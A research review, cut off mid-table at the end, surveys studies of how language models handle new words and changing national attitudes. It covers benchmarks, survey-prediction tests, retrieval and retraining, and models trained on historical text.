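Critics say AI research too often treats culture as a fixed trait of a country. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) surveyed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 12% of the papers listed a failure to deal with change. It describes the field's benchmarks as largely static collections of examples or facts. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) compares tests about national foods and holidays to the lists of traits that anthropologists compiled in the early 20th century.

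Other critics focus on what such tests leave out. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that fixed example answers cannot capture culture as something people do. *CURE* (2025) proposes using "thin" tests of facts alongside "thick" tests, in which a model has to interpret a situation and people's roles in it. Thick tests can still go out of date, since the right way to behave in a situation may change.

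Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *CALM*, saying that most methods for improving models treat culture as static background knowledge. Their system builds an internal representation of the relevant culture and revises answers that don't match it. This might stop a model from recommending beef to a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city. But the system checks answers against what the model has already learned, so it seems unable to detect when the model's knowledge of Varanasi is ten years out of date.

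Starting with a snapshot still makes sense. A model has to tell countries apart before it can follow changes within them, and Daryani and colleagues found that four recent models generally placed countries close to their latest survey results. Researchers also need snapshots to measure change, since the World Values Survey is itself a series of them. The criticism therefore applies mainly to tests that are undated or never repeated. *NewTerm* (2024) avoids this problem with a largely automatic method for building a new test from each year's additions to dictionaries.

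### How a model reads an unfamiliar word

Vocabulary is a good place to begin testing whether models follow cultural change, because researchers can often date a word's first appearance.

Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before pretraining. When a word isn't in that vocabulary, the software splits it into smaller tokens that are, down to single characters if necessary. "Doomscrolling" might become "doom", "scroll" and "ing". The model combines the associations it learned for each piece during training with the rest of the passage, and may well infer that doomscrolling is something gloomy that people do on a screen. The pieces of an abbreviation such as "yyds", Chinese internet slang for "the greatest of all time", provide much less information about its meaning.

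A familiar word with a new meaning can mislead a model more than a new word can. Among drivers of electric cars, "ice" can mean petrol or diesel cars that take up charging spaces. Nearly everything the model has learned about the word concerns frozen water, and the spelling is the same, so only the surrounding text can indicate the new meaning.

*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) tested how language models handle new words, using some of a collection of 2,505 English neologisms, mostly from 2020 to 2023. It sorted them into three groups: terms for new concepts, such as "long covid", combinations of existing parts, such as "doomscrolling", and old words with new meanings, such as "ice". One test put each neologism into a gap in a passage and compared the model's perplexity with its perplexity for 5,000 common words in the same gap. Old words with new meanings had the lowest perplexity,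 meaning they were the easiest to predict, but they got the worst definitions and translations because models tended to give the usual meaning. Terms for new concepts were the hardest to predict but got the best definitions and translations.

Phrases made of familiar words can mislead a model in the same way. An "angel shot" is a code that tells a bartender a customer feels unsafe, but one model described it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) found that models defined queer slang better when the prompt indicated that the term was slang or used it in a sentence. This is consistent with models otherwise defaulting to the ordinary meaning.

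Zheng and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services translated 100 English sentences into Chinese. The models, all now obsolete, translated about 34–47% of the sentences correctly when they contained a neologism, but 67–73% when the researchers replaced the neologism with an ordinary word that fitted. Missing training data cannot fully explain the difference, because neologisms from before 2020 also lowered accuracy.

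### Words from after the cutoff

In the much more recent *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 Korean neologisms from newspapers, chat messages, video comments and other sources. They tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. The table gives the average share of correct answers for the 13 commercial models.

| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
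|---|---|---|
| Define the word on its own | 35% | 11% |
| Define it after reading one sentence that uses it | 52% | 31% |
| Choose the word that fits a gap, from four options | 91% | 83% |
| Identify how the word was formed | 54% | 49% |
| Identify how it was formed, given its definition | 57% | 59% |

Models probably worked out some of the 11% from the parts of the words. Some words may also be older than their recorded dates, which show only the earliest use the researchers found.

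Models' knowledge of new words, like their knowledge of facts, declines well before the cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, whose cutoff is February 2026, defined 71% of the words that lexicographers had listed for 2020 but only 41% of those for 2024. In a closer comparison of five models, each defined 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year. The models did better on older words partly because those words had appeared in more documents, but age still made a difference after Kim and colleagues accounted for this. *NewTerm* had also found that models with later cutoffs often still didn't know all the new terms.

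The high scores for filling gaps are weaker evidence of understanding. Models chose the right word 86% of the time even when they couldn't define it, probably because the other options fitted badly. Lee and colleagues used a similar task in which some wrong options were close in meaning or form to the right word. The best of their nine models, GPT-5.4, scored only 66%, and linguistics students did better on a sample of the questions.

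Colloquial words were the hardest to define. Given only the word, the commercial models defined 37% of institutional terms, 32% of terms from popular culture and 27% of colloquial terms. Many institutional terms combine whole words, so their parts show the meaning. Half of the colloquial terms are blends or abbreviations, which leave out some of those clues. Adding a sentence of context raised scores by 20–21 percentage points for colloquial and popular terms, but only 13 for institutional ones.

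Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both left out old words with new meanings because they are hard to date, so most of the direct evidence that such words are especially misleading comes from older models. Two KoAGE results suggest that the problem remains. Models can mistake a new acronym for an existing word, as with the "TACO trade", a market phrase that stands for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Definitions also improved models' accuracy at identifying how a word was formed by only 3 points for words from before the cutoff, compared with 11 points for later words. Kim and colleagues suggest that models keep their existing analysis of a familiar word even when they have the correct definition.

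### Adding examples, definitions or search

Kim and colleagues also gave three models web search and had them define words from after their cutoffs.

| Model | Words tested | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Search helped all three models considerably, but even with it the best model failed to fully define 30% of the words. Of the 46 words that were new to all three, there were nine that no model fully defined with search. At least one model defined two of those nine correctly from a single example sentence, so a search result isn't always better than seeing the word in use. The samples are small, and differences of about ten points could be due to chance.

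An example sentence also helped in Lee and colleagues' study, raising the average definition score from 5.9 to 7.2 out of 10 and reducing the decline in scores for more recent words.

Xie and colleagues tested how giving models definitions affects their ability to choose the right meme. They collected 1,458 phrases that had spread as memes on the Chinese internet and wrote 1,268 questions, each a sentence with a gap and five memes to choose from. GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time without definitions and 90% with them. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 81% to 90%. Three people without definitions averaged 89% on a sample of 240 questions. Definitions therefore brought these 2024 models up to the human level, although the task only required them to recognise the right phrase.

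A search can find a definition only if someone has written one, and a very new word may appear only in people's posts. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could define 1,127 Chinese buzzwords from social media posts, with about 31 posts for each word. The researchers first identified the words each model could already define without help. With the posts and the best prompting method the researchers developed, GPT-4o's definitions scored 3.75 out of 5 for accuracy on those words and 2.71 on the others. The others may have been harder words, but the posts did not make up for the missing knowledge.

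Choosing useful posts is difficult too. One post consisted of the question "What is the gutlessness fee?", which uses the buzzword without explaining it. Huang and colleagues tried selecting ten posts per word with a standard method for picking dictionary examples, which favours sentences of suitable length without rare words. With three of the four prompting methods, this produced less accurate definitions than ten random posts did. A retrieval system has the same difficulty because it must select examples that explain a word before the model knows what the word means.

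### Using new words

A model that can define a word may still fail to use it properly. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 translated only 53% of the sentences well even when it had passed three other tests of the neologism. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Chinese neologisms that rely on the sound or shape of characters, such as "886" for "bye-bye". For several kinds of wordplay, models could describe the meaning but gave a paraphrase when asked to restore the original expression. Most of the 18 models also defined fewer than 40% of the 4,759 expressions correctly.

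Some tests found no such gap. Xie and colleagues had seven models explain 240 memes and write example sentences for them, then had people rate both. For every model, the raters approved of slightly more example sentences than explanations. DeepSeek-V3, the best model, scored 77% for its examples and 74% for its explanations.

Most of these tests give the model the word or mark the place where it belongs, so they don't show whether a model would use a new word unprompted. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this with a simulation based on 25 Korean words of known origin. For each word, four copies of a model discussed the situation that produced it over twelve rounds. The prompt didn't contain the word or instruct the models to invent one.

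In trials with three models, the copies settled on a name for the situation in 8–24% of conversations. Giving them personalities and a realistic community raised this to 38–84%, and adding a neutral sentence about how Korean forms words raised it to 88–94%. Across all the models tested with both additions, 32% of the names they invented were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the words people had coined for the same situations. The sentence about word formation may have caused part of this difference, since its wording affected how often the models abbreviated.

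## Tests of whether models follow changing attitudes

Researchers track attitudes through repeated surveys, because an attitude has no first appearance that can be dated, as a new word does. In 1996, 70% of Bangladeshis who gave an answer thought that army rule was a very bad way to govern their country. By 2018, only 39% did. A model that had followed this change would give clearly different answers for the two years, each close to that year's survey result.

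### Asking a model to predict a survey

In most of these tests, researchers give a model a country, a year, and a survey question with its possible answers, then ask what percentage of the country's people would have chosen each answer that year. They compare this predicted response distribution with the real one.

Researchers can also get a prediction by having the model play one respondent after another and counting the answers. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods on 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and political ideology. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either stated the percentages directly or answered 20 times as a randomly chosen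 member of the group.

The stated percentages were closer to the real ones in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. The simulated respondents agreed with one another far too much, and on many questions all 20 gave the same answer. The study covers only one year, so it can't show whether a model follows change, but it supports the method that the studies of change use.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

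Comparing a prediction with a survey, or one survey with another, requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the normalised Wasserstein distance. For a question with K answers in a fixed order, such as "very good" to "very bad", it is:

W(p, q) = Σ |F_p(j) − F_q(j)| / (K − 1)

Here p and q are the two distributions, and F_p(j) is the share of people in p who chose answer j or an earlier one. The sum runs over every answer except the last. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when everyone in one distribution chose the first answer and everyone in the other chose the last.

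The table works this out for the question about army rule. A running total adds each answer's share to the shares above it.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

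The gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points, or 0.756. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of answers, gives a distance of about 0.25. To turn the 1996 answers into the 2018 answers, the average respondent would have to move about three-quarters of a step on a three-step scale. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini's stated percentages in the American study differed from the real ones by about 0.09 on average.

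The most common answer in Bangladesh was "very bad" in both years, so a test that scored only the most common answer would show no change. Such a test can also show a change when answers barely changed. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common American view of the conflict between unemployed people and people with jobs went from "not very strong" to "strong", but the distance between the two surveys was only 0.024. The distance between two random samples of 500 people from an unchanged population is typically about 0.016, so much of the difference between the surveys may be due to chance.

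### The same question in two different years

Both examples come from *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind. It uses 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which returns to subjects such as religion, family and the environment about once a decade. Each test item pairs an earlier and a later survey in which people in one country answered the same question. The 10,360 pairs cover 72 countries, with surveys dated from 1985 to 2022.

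The researchers tested six models, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, both released in 2026. A model that knows nothing about a country will fail for reasons unrelated to change. To reduce this problem, the researchers had each model make a prediction with no year in the prompt. They then dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations where this undated prediction was furthest from every available survey, which left 7,767 pairs for each model.

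The next table gives the range across the six models. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey. The last column leaves out pairs where the model made the same prediction for both years.

| Real change between the surveys | Pairs before filtering | Both predictions accurate | Identical predictions for both years | Median predicted change as a share of real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
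| Stable (up to 0.03) | 2,607 | 54–80% | – | – |
| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 5,535 | 44–66% | 16–56% | 60–95% |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 1,828 | 23–37% | 12–46% | 38–50% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 390 | 10–20% | 10–33% | 26–40% |

Some of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable for a model whose predictions hardly change. If two surveys are more than 0.20 apart, no single prediction can be within 0.10 of both. Saha and colleagues checked this by using each model's undated prediction for both years. This prediction was accurate for both years in none of the very strong pairs, so the 10–20% in the table shows that the models have some knowledge of change. But for stable and moderate pairs, where attitudes had moved little, the models were less accurate with the year in the prompt than without it.

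Comparing each prediction with both surveys gives the clearest sign that the models' picture of attitudes is static. In 80–87% of pairs with at least moderate change, both predictions were closer to the same survey. For example, a model's predictions of Canadian attitudes to abortion in 1999 and 2022 might both resemble the 1999 answers. Each prediction was closest to its own year's survey in only 9–15% of pairs.

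When a model gave different predictions after a very strong shift, it usually moved them in the right direction but not far enough. The models also predicted change that hadn't happened. In 30–36% of the stable pairs, a model's two predictions differed by more than 0.03.

Putting a year in the prompt brought predictions closer to that year's survey in 20–44% of cases and pushed them further away about as often. But when attitudes had shifted very strongly, naming the earlier year reduced the error for all six models, by between 0.03 and 0.05 on average, while naming the later year made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to hold some information about past attitudes, which a date can bring out when those attitudes were very different.

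The newest models were only somewhat better. GPT-5.4 was accurate for both years in 20% of very strong pairs, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 gave identical predictions much less often than GPT-4o, but when its predictions differed, they captured a smaller share of the real change.

### Where models follow change best

Models followed changing attitudes much better on some subjects than on others. On International Social Survey Programme questions where attitudes had shifted strongly or very strongly, they were accurate for both years on 40% of questions about family life and 20% of those about social inequality. Their answers moved in the right direction on 94% of the family questions and about half of the inequality questions.

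Knowing a country's attitudes is different from knowing how they changed, as the results on World Values Survey questions about democracy show. When attitudes were stable, the models were accurate for both years on 71% of these questions, one of the best results for any subject. When attitudes had undergone a strong or very strong shift, accuracy was 17%, the worst result for any subject.

Saha and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that views on family life have moved in a similar direction in many countries, and people have written a lot about this trend. Opinions about government may depend more on events in each country, such as a coup or a corruption scandal, and can move either way. A model that applied a general trend to every country would do well on family questions and poorly on political ones.

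The models' accuracy on changed attitudes also differed by region. In the World Values Survey, they were about equally accurate on stable attitudes in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa, at 71–73%. After large shifts, accuracy was 35% for Western countries and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. The gap between regions was smaller in the other survey programme.

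### Countries moving across a map

Daryani and colleagues looked at whole countries instead of single questions, mapping 40 of them on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and uses questions on topics such as God, abortion and respect for authority. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. They put the ten underlying survey questions to four models, ten times each, and used the averaged percentages to place each country.

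A typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. With only the country in the prompt, the models placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed positions. With no country in the prompt, the error was 0.49 to 0.62 units. Four of the five least accurate placements were in East and Southeast Asia: Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

| Model | Average error for the latest survey | Countries where the latest survey was the closest | Average years behind the latest survey | Share of movement captured in steadily changing countries | Reversals reproduced |
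|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 56% | 4.5 | 56% | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 36% | 7.0 | 45% | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 42% | 6.0 | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 58% | 4.7 | 68% | 0 of 6 |

The third and fourth columns use predictions without a year and leave out four countries that barely moved. For the last two columns, the researchers named each survey's year and compared the model's path across the map with the country's real path. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, every model fell well short of the real distance. Across all 36 countries that moved, the shortfall was statistically clear only for Claude and GPT. The models also showed more movement than the surveys did in the four countries that barely moved, though four countries are too few to prove much.

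Nearly every country in the sample drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get most directions right by predicting that drift everywhere. To test whether the models also had the timing right, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's predicted movements between periods, so that its prediction for 2005–2012 might be compared with the country's real movement in 2012–2017. If a model had placed changes in the right period, shuffling should reduce the agreement. Shuffling reduced agreement for Gemini in every version of the analysis and for Claude and GPT in some versions. It made no clear difference for Qwen, which had captured the most movement in the steadily changing countries.

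Countries whose values reversed direction are a harder test because a model that follows the general trend will get them wrong. Of the seven apparent reversals, the researchers dropped Vietnam's after a second measure of its values showed no turn. That left India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, there were 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. A model succeeded if its path turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half of the real distance around the turn. The models succeeded four times, twice for Japan and once each for Indonesia and Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned almost exactly back on itself in the right year but covered only 19% of the real distance.

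### How far behind the models are

An average lag of 4.5 to 7 years suggests that models describe the recent past rather than the present. But the lag cannot be negative, because there are no future surveys to compare the models with. Any error therefore counts as lag, and even a model that guessed would appear to be behind.

Of the 36 countries that moved, 22 had three surveys and 14 had four. Picking one survey at random for each country would match the latest about 30% of the time and be 1.2 surveys behind on average. The four models matched the latest survey for 36–58% of countries and were 0.7 to 1.0 surveys behind. All four did better than chance, though Claude, at 36%, was not much better. The median lag for Gemini and Qwen was zero.

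ChronoCulture leads to a similar conclusion for single questions. The models' undated predictions were closest to the newest available survey in only 46–48% of cases. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the paper also gives the rates expected by chance. When there were two surveys, the newer one was closer 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. With three or more, the newest was closest 36% of the time, against 31% by chance. The models lean slightly towards recent attitudes, but their answer to any one question may well resemble a survey from decades ago.

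*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) seems at first to conflict with this. It compared models' answers to 75 questions with the last three rounds of the World Values Survey and found that, on average, the answers matched the latest round most closely. The prompts named neither a country nor a year, so the models gave a general picture of how people respond.

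The results are compatible, because a model can be closest to the latest survey on average without being closest to it in most individual cases. Daryani and colleagues also found that all four models had their smallest average error on the latest survey, but the margins were small. Claude's average error was 0.180 for the latest survey and 0.184 for the one before.

The selection of countries may also have strengthened the result for recent opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu used only five to eight countries for each model and chose them by how well the model matched each country's answers in the latest round. A country whose answers the model matched better in an earlier round would have been less likely to be included. Most of the chosen countries were wealthy, including Australia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

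All three studies are consistent with a model that combines text from many dates into one main picture of each country and has a rough estimate of the direction in which societies have been moving. Such a model would place countries well, change its predictions too little from year to year, and miss reversals. This is an inference from the models' answers that nobody has confirmed by examining their weights.

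### What the surveys leave out

Rounds of the World Values Survey are about five years apart, and some countries miss one, so an attitude could rise and fall between surveys without the data showing it. Saha and colleagues compare only the first and last available surveys for most of their analysis, so they may also classify an attitude as stable when it changed and then changed back.

The missing answers tend to concern politically or morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious or post-conflict societies. Nine of the 40 countries on the map lacked at least one of the 13 measures that determine a country's position, and Iraq had only eight of them. In Egypt, the researchers had to leave out attitudes to abortion and homosexuality. Where interviewers do ask such questions, some people may give a safe answer instead of an honest one.

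National figures also hide differences between groups. Half of a country might accept a practice, with support at 80% among the young and 20% among the old. A model could then predict the national figure correctly but be wrong about both groups. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's predictions were less accurate for conservative Americans than for moderates. Neither study of changing attitudes tested groups within countries.

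The surveys also end too early to test what happens after a model's training ends. The data run to 2022 in ChronoCulture and 2023 in the map study, and the next round of the World Values Survey was not yet available when Saha and colleagues wrote. GPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, has a cutoff of October 2023. All the models could have been trained on text written during and after the survey period, possibly including published survey results. Their errors concern changes that their training text covered, so frozen weights can't be the cause. Attitudes that shift after a cutoff are presumably even harder to track, since a model can only predict them by extrapolating from past trends.

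### What stated percentages measure

A poor prediction doesn't prove that the weights lack the information. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may contain information about past attitudes that a simple instruction with a year in it fails to bring out. Calderon and colleagues found that models could recall many facts only after writing out intermediate reasoning. Saha and colleagues limited each reply to 120 tokens and allowed only the percentages, which left no room for written reasoning. A model that could first write out relevant information about Bangladesh in 1996 might do better.

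The wording of the prompt also affects the percentages. When Saha and colleagues tried two other versions of the instructions on 300 pairs, Llama's predictions moved by 0.06 and 0.07 on average. Most of the real changes in attitudes were smaller than 0.10, so rewording the prompt can shift a prediction as much as real attitudes shifted over a decade or more. The main patterns were the same with all three versions, so the overall findings are more trustworthy than any single prediction.

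The language of the prompt can also affect how well models predict survey answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested eight models on ten countries, both in English and in the language of each country's national questionnaire. Prompting in the local language brought predictions closer to that country's answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The studies of changing attitudes used English prompts, so they may underestimate what models know about countries where people mostly write in other languages.

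### Predicting attitudes and expressing them

A model can also predict a population's attitudes without expressing them, just as a person can know about a culture without being fluent in it. It may correctly predict the share of people in a country who think a mother's job harms her young children, yet write a story in which the mother stays at home, or advise a user as though every mother works.

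Post-training can change the opinions a model expresses. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) put questions from international surveys to nine open models before and after training on people's preferences between answers. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each answer, rather than requesting percentages for a population. All the models' answers matched those of Nigerian respondents more closely than those of Americans before this training, but the reverse was true afterwards.

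Those models are now old, and the comparison was between countries, not years. The comparison still shows that the attitudes in a model's answers can shift without any change in the population they supposedly reflect. A developer could improve a model's predictions for Nigeria in 2026 and still release an assistant whose own answers have moved further from Nigerian opinion. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the stories, advice and letters a model writes with new surveys as they come out.

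## Whether retrieval or retraining can keep a model culturally current

The models in the attitude studies answered from their weights alone. They could have used a search tool to look up a recent poll or a guide to local manners, though newer training text might have made the search unnecessary. Researchers have tested both retrieval and retraining on culture, but rarely on the same model over several years of change.

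### What search adds

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answer questions about national cultures from their weights alone, from passages in a cultural knowledge base, and from Google search results. The knowledge base was built from four existing collections of cultural data. The study used small models that are now old (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2 7B), and only Gemini could search the web.

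There were three sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Everyday life:** about 34,000 questions on subjects such as food, sport and family in ten countries.
- **Norms:** about 2,600 short stories, each followed by a question about whether a character's behaviour is acceptable in a given country.
- **Stereotypes:** about 4,600 questions that describe someone as, for example, "a fighter" and offer four nationalities. The only right answer is that the model is unsure.

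Search gave Gemini its best results on everyday life and norms. On questions about Ethiopia, its accuracy was 60.3% unaided, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base, and 74.2% with search. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the unaided model chose Real Madrid, while the model with search chose "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

The knowledge base was less reliable. It helped GPT-4o-mini with everyday life, but OLMo did just as well without it. Retrieved passages often matched only the country or only the situation. In two of the four collections, 19% and 25% of the entries were about the United States.

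Search made stereotyped answers more common, probably because web pages that repeat a stereotype look like evidence for it. Without search, Gemini was the best of all the systems at declining to guess a nationality, but with search it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

The researchers also tested open-ended writing by turning ten of the questions into story requests. They set each story in all ten countries and had Gemini write three versions with each method. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4. The ratings showed no detectable difference between the methods (p = 0.827, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences this large).

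This result may understate what search can do. Gemini with search sometimes summarised what a story could contain instead of telling one, and raters marked those answers down. Retrieval also made some stories more specific. Asked for a story about a shared meal in Mexico, the unaided model wrote something generic, while both retrieval methods produced stories with named dishes and games.

But Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that retrieval mainly helped with knowledge of a culture rather than fluency in it. A story can name the right dishes and still not sound as if a Mexican wrote it. Search results describe a culture from outside, so how the grandmother in the story speaks to her son-in-law still depends on what the model learned in training. The study compared countries rather than years, so it didn't test whether the retrieved pages described current customs.

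### Examples instead of descriptions

A retrieval system could also supply samples of the writing itself. Old books make a convenient test because researchers know what the right style looks like. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. The prompt gave the year and one or twenty examples. A classifier that estimates when a text was written placed most of the continuations in the 21st century, and twenty examples worked no better than one.

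Fine-tuning worked better. After training on about 2,000 period passages, GPT-4o-mini produced text that the classifier dated much like the real books. Experts were harder to fool in a separate test, where they saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a period book. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, a fine-tuned model's answer 30% and GPT-4o's 10%.

Newer models need much less help. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831–1930. Many require a model to write a passage as a particular kind of writer would, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. The table shows how well the models' passages suited the writer and period, how far their style was from the target date, and how well they passed for human writing of the time. Authentic passages average 90 on the first measure.

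| Model | Suits writer and period | Style too modern by | Passes as authentic (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 79 years | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 28 years | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 54 | 3 years | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 | 72 | 7 years | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71 | 4 years | 24 |

GPT-6 Astra gets the date nearly right from a short description, but its passages read as pastiche. Characters in its 19th-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and its women are too pious. A model that had just read an article on current slang might make the same kind of mistake by putting a new word in every sentence. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's style far more convincing but lowered its score on filling gaps in period texts from 66% to 39%.

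These models had already learned a great deal about the 19th century during training, so the prompt only had to direct them to that knowledge. But a model's weights contain nothing about customs that arise after its cutoff, so the context has to describe those customs.

### Weights that carry a period's attitudes

Models trained only on old text show most clearly that weights absorb attitudes along with language. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used it to complete sentences adapted from opinion polls. Its completions described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences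 were hostile to harmony. The researchers sampled each answer repeatedly and, among the coherent ones, gave priority to the most frequent position.

Yakura and colleagues then had 240 British and American adults predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people a century ago had valued being kind and honest. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that Talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed, because the written record is partial and unevenly preserved.

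A model trained on a period's text also picks up its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued in the style of a newspaper column. One produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other wrote a mock demographic report with invented numbers. The prompt named the topic, so this doesn't show how often such text would appear unprompted.

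Much smaller amounts of text can also shift a model's answers. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, each on a single week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. Each copy then completed sentences based on questions from American surveys in 2020, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary".

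The researchers compared the probabilities with the answers of people who relied on that outlet. The correlation was 0.458 for the tuned models and 0.274 for BERT without the news. The tuned models accounted for about a fifth of the variation in survey answers (0.458² ≈ 0.21). Predictions were better for audiences that followed the news closely.

*Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing frequent retraining. The researchers collected tweets from 21,576 British users over the 35 weeks from November 2019 to June 2020 and trained a separate LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B on each week's tweets. Training each adapter took about 20 minutes on two chips. They then asked the model YouGov's weekly question about the nation's mood, using each adapter in turn.

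The model's results rose and fell with the survey for "scared", "sad", "happy", "frustrated", "bored" and "energetic". Fear peaked in both when the government announced the first lockdown. But for "optimistic", the model's results moved in the opposite direction. An ordinary emotion classifier made the same mistake on the same tweets, so the cause was probably how people express optimism on Twitter rather than how the model was trained. The method also tracked some opinions about the health service, the prime minister and the government, although the comparisons for the health service and the prime minister used only nine monthly surveys.

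Correlation measures whether two series move together, so the model could have scored well even if it was wrong about how many people were scared. In an early trial, adapters that learned to predict the tweets more accurately matched the surveys less well.

The choice of text matters as much as its date. *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (2021) compared GPT-2, which predates the pandemic, with three versions fine-tuned on pandemic tweets. Sentiment towards Chinese people was decisively negative in all three. But GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, so some of the difference may come from how Twitter differs from the rest of the web rather than from changes between 2019 and 2020.

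### A 2019 model and the pandemic

Old weights may also contain enough to predict some later attitudes. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) tested this with GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared. Each prompt introduced a speaker as either a lifelong Republican and Trump voter or a lifelong Democrat and Clinton voter. It then described a new coronavirus pandemic as a major political issue and named one controversy, such as compulsory masks.

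The researchers generated 500 completions per party for each of 179 wordings of 49 controversies. Software scored each completion by whether it was closer in meaning to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea". In 84% of cases, the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as in later surveys, compared with about half expected from guessing.

The outcome was harder to predict in 2019 than it seems now. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and psychologists had linked conservatism to a fear of contamination. GPT-3 did get some controversies wrong. The conservatives it simulated were more supportive than the liberals of requiring proof of vaccination to board a plane or enter a bar, and its answers on closing schools were inconsistent.

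The test was lenient because the prompt already identified the subject as controversial and because only the direction of the gap counted, not its size or the overall level of support. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the pandemic mostly moved American politics further along the course it was already on. A frozen model should do well in such cases but badly when an event changes that course. They suggest using such failures to find the moments when history took an unexpected turn.

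### Why newer text can still leave a lag

Training on text up to last month doesn't make the average training text a month old. As an illustration, suppose that the amount people write each year doubles every three years, and that a developer trains on all of it equally. The average age of the text is then:

3 / ln 2 ≈ 4.3 years

If support for some practice has been rising by two percentage points a year, and writers express the views of their time, the average text understates current support by about nine points (2 points a year × 4.3 years). A model that reproduces this average will be about nine points behind when its training text ends, and nearly two more after ten months in use.

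Other mixtures give different results under the same assumptions about attitudes:

| Training text (invented cases) | Average age | Support understated by |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty years of text, equal amounts from each year | 10 years | 20 points |
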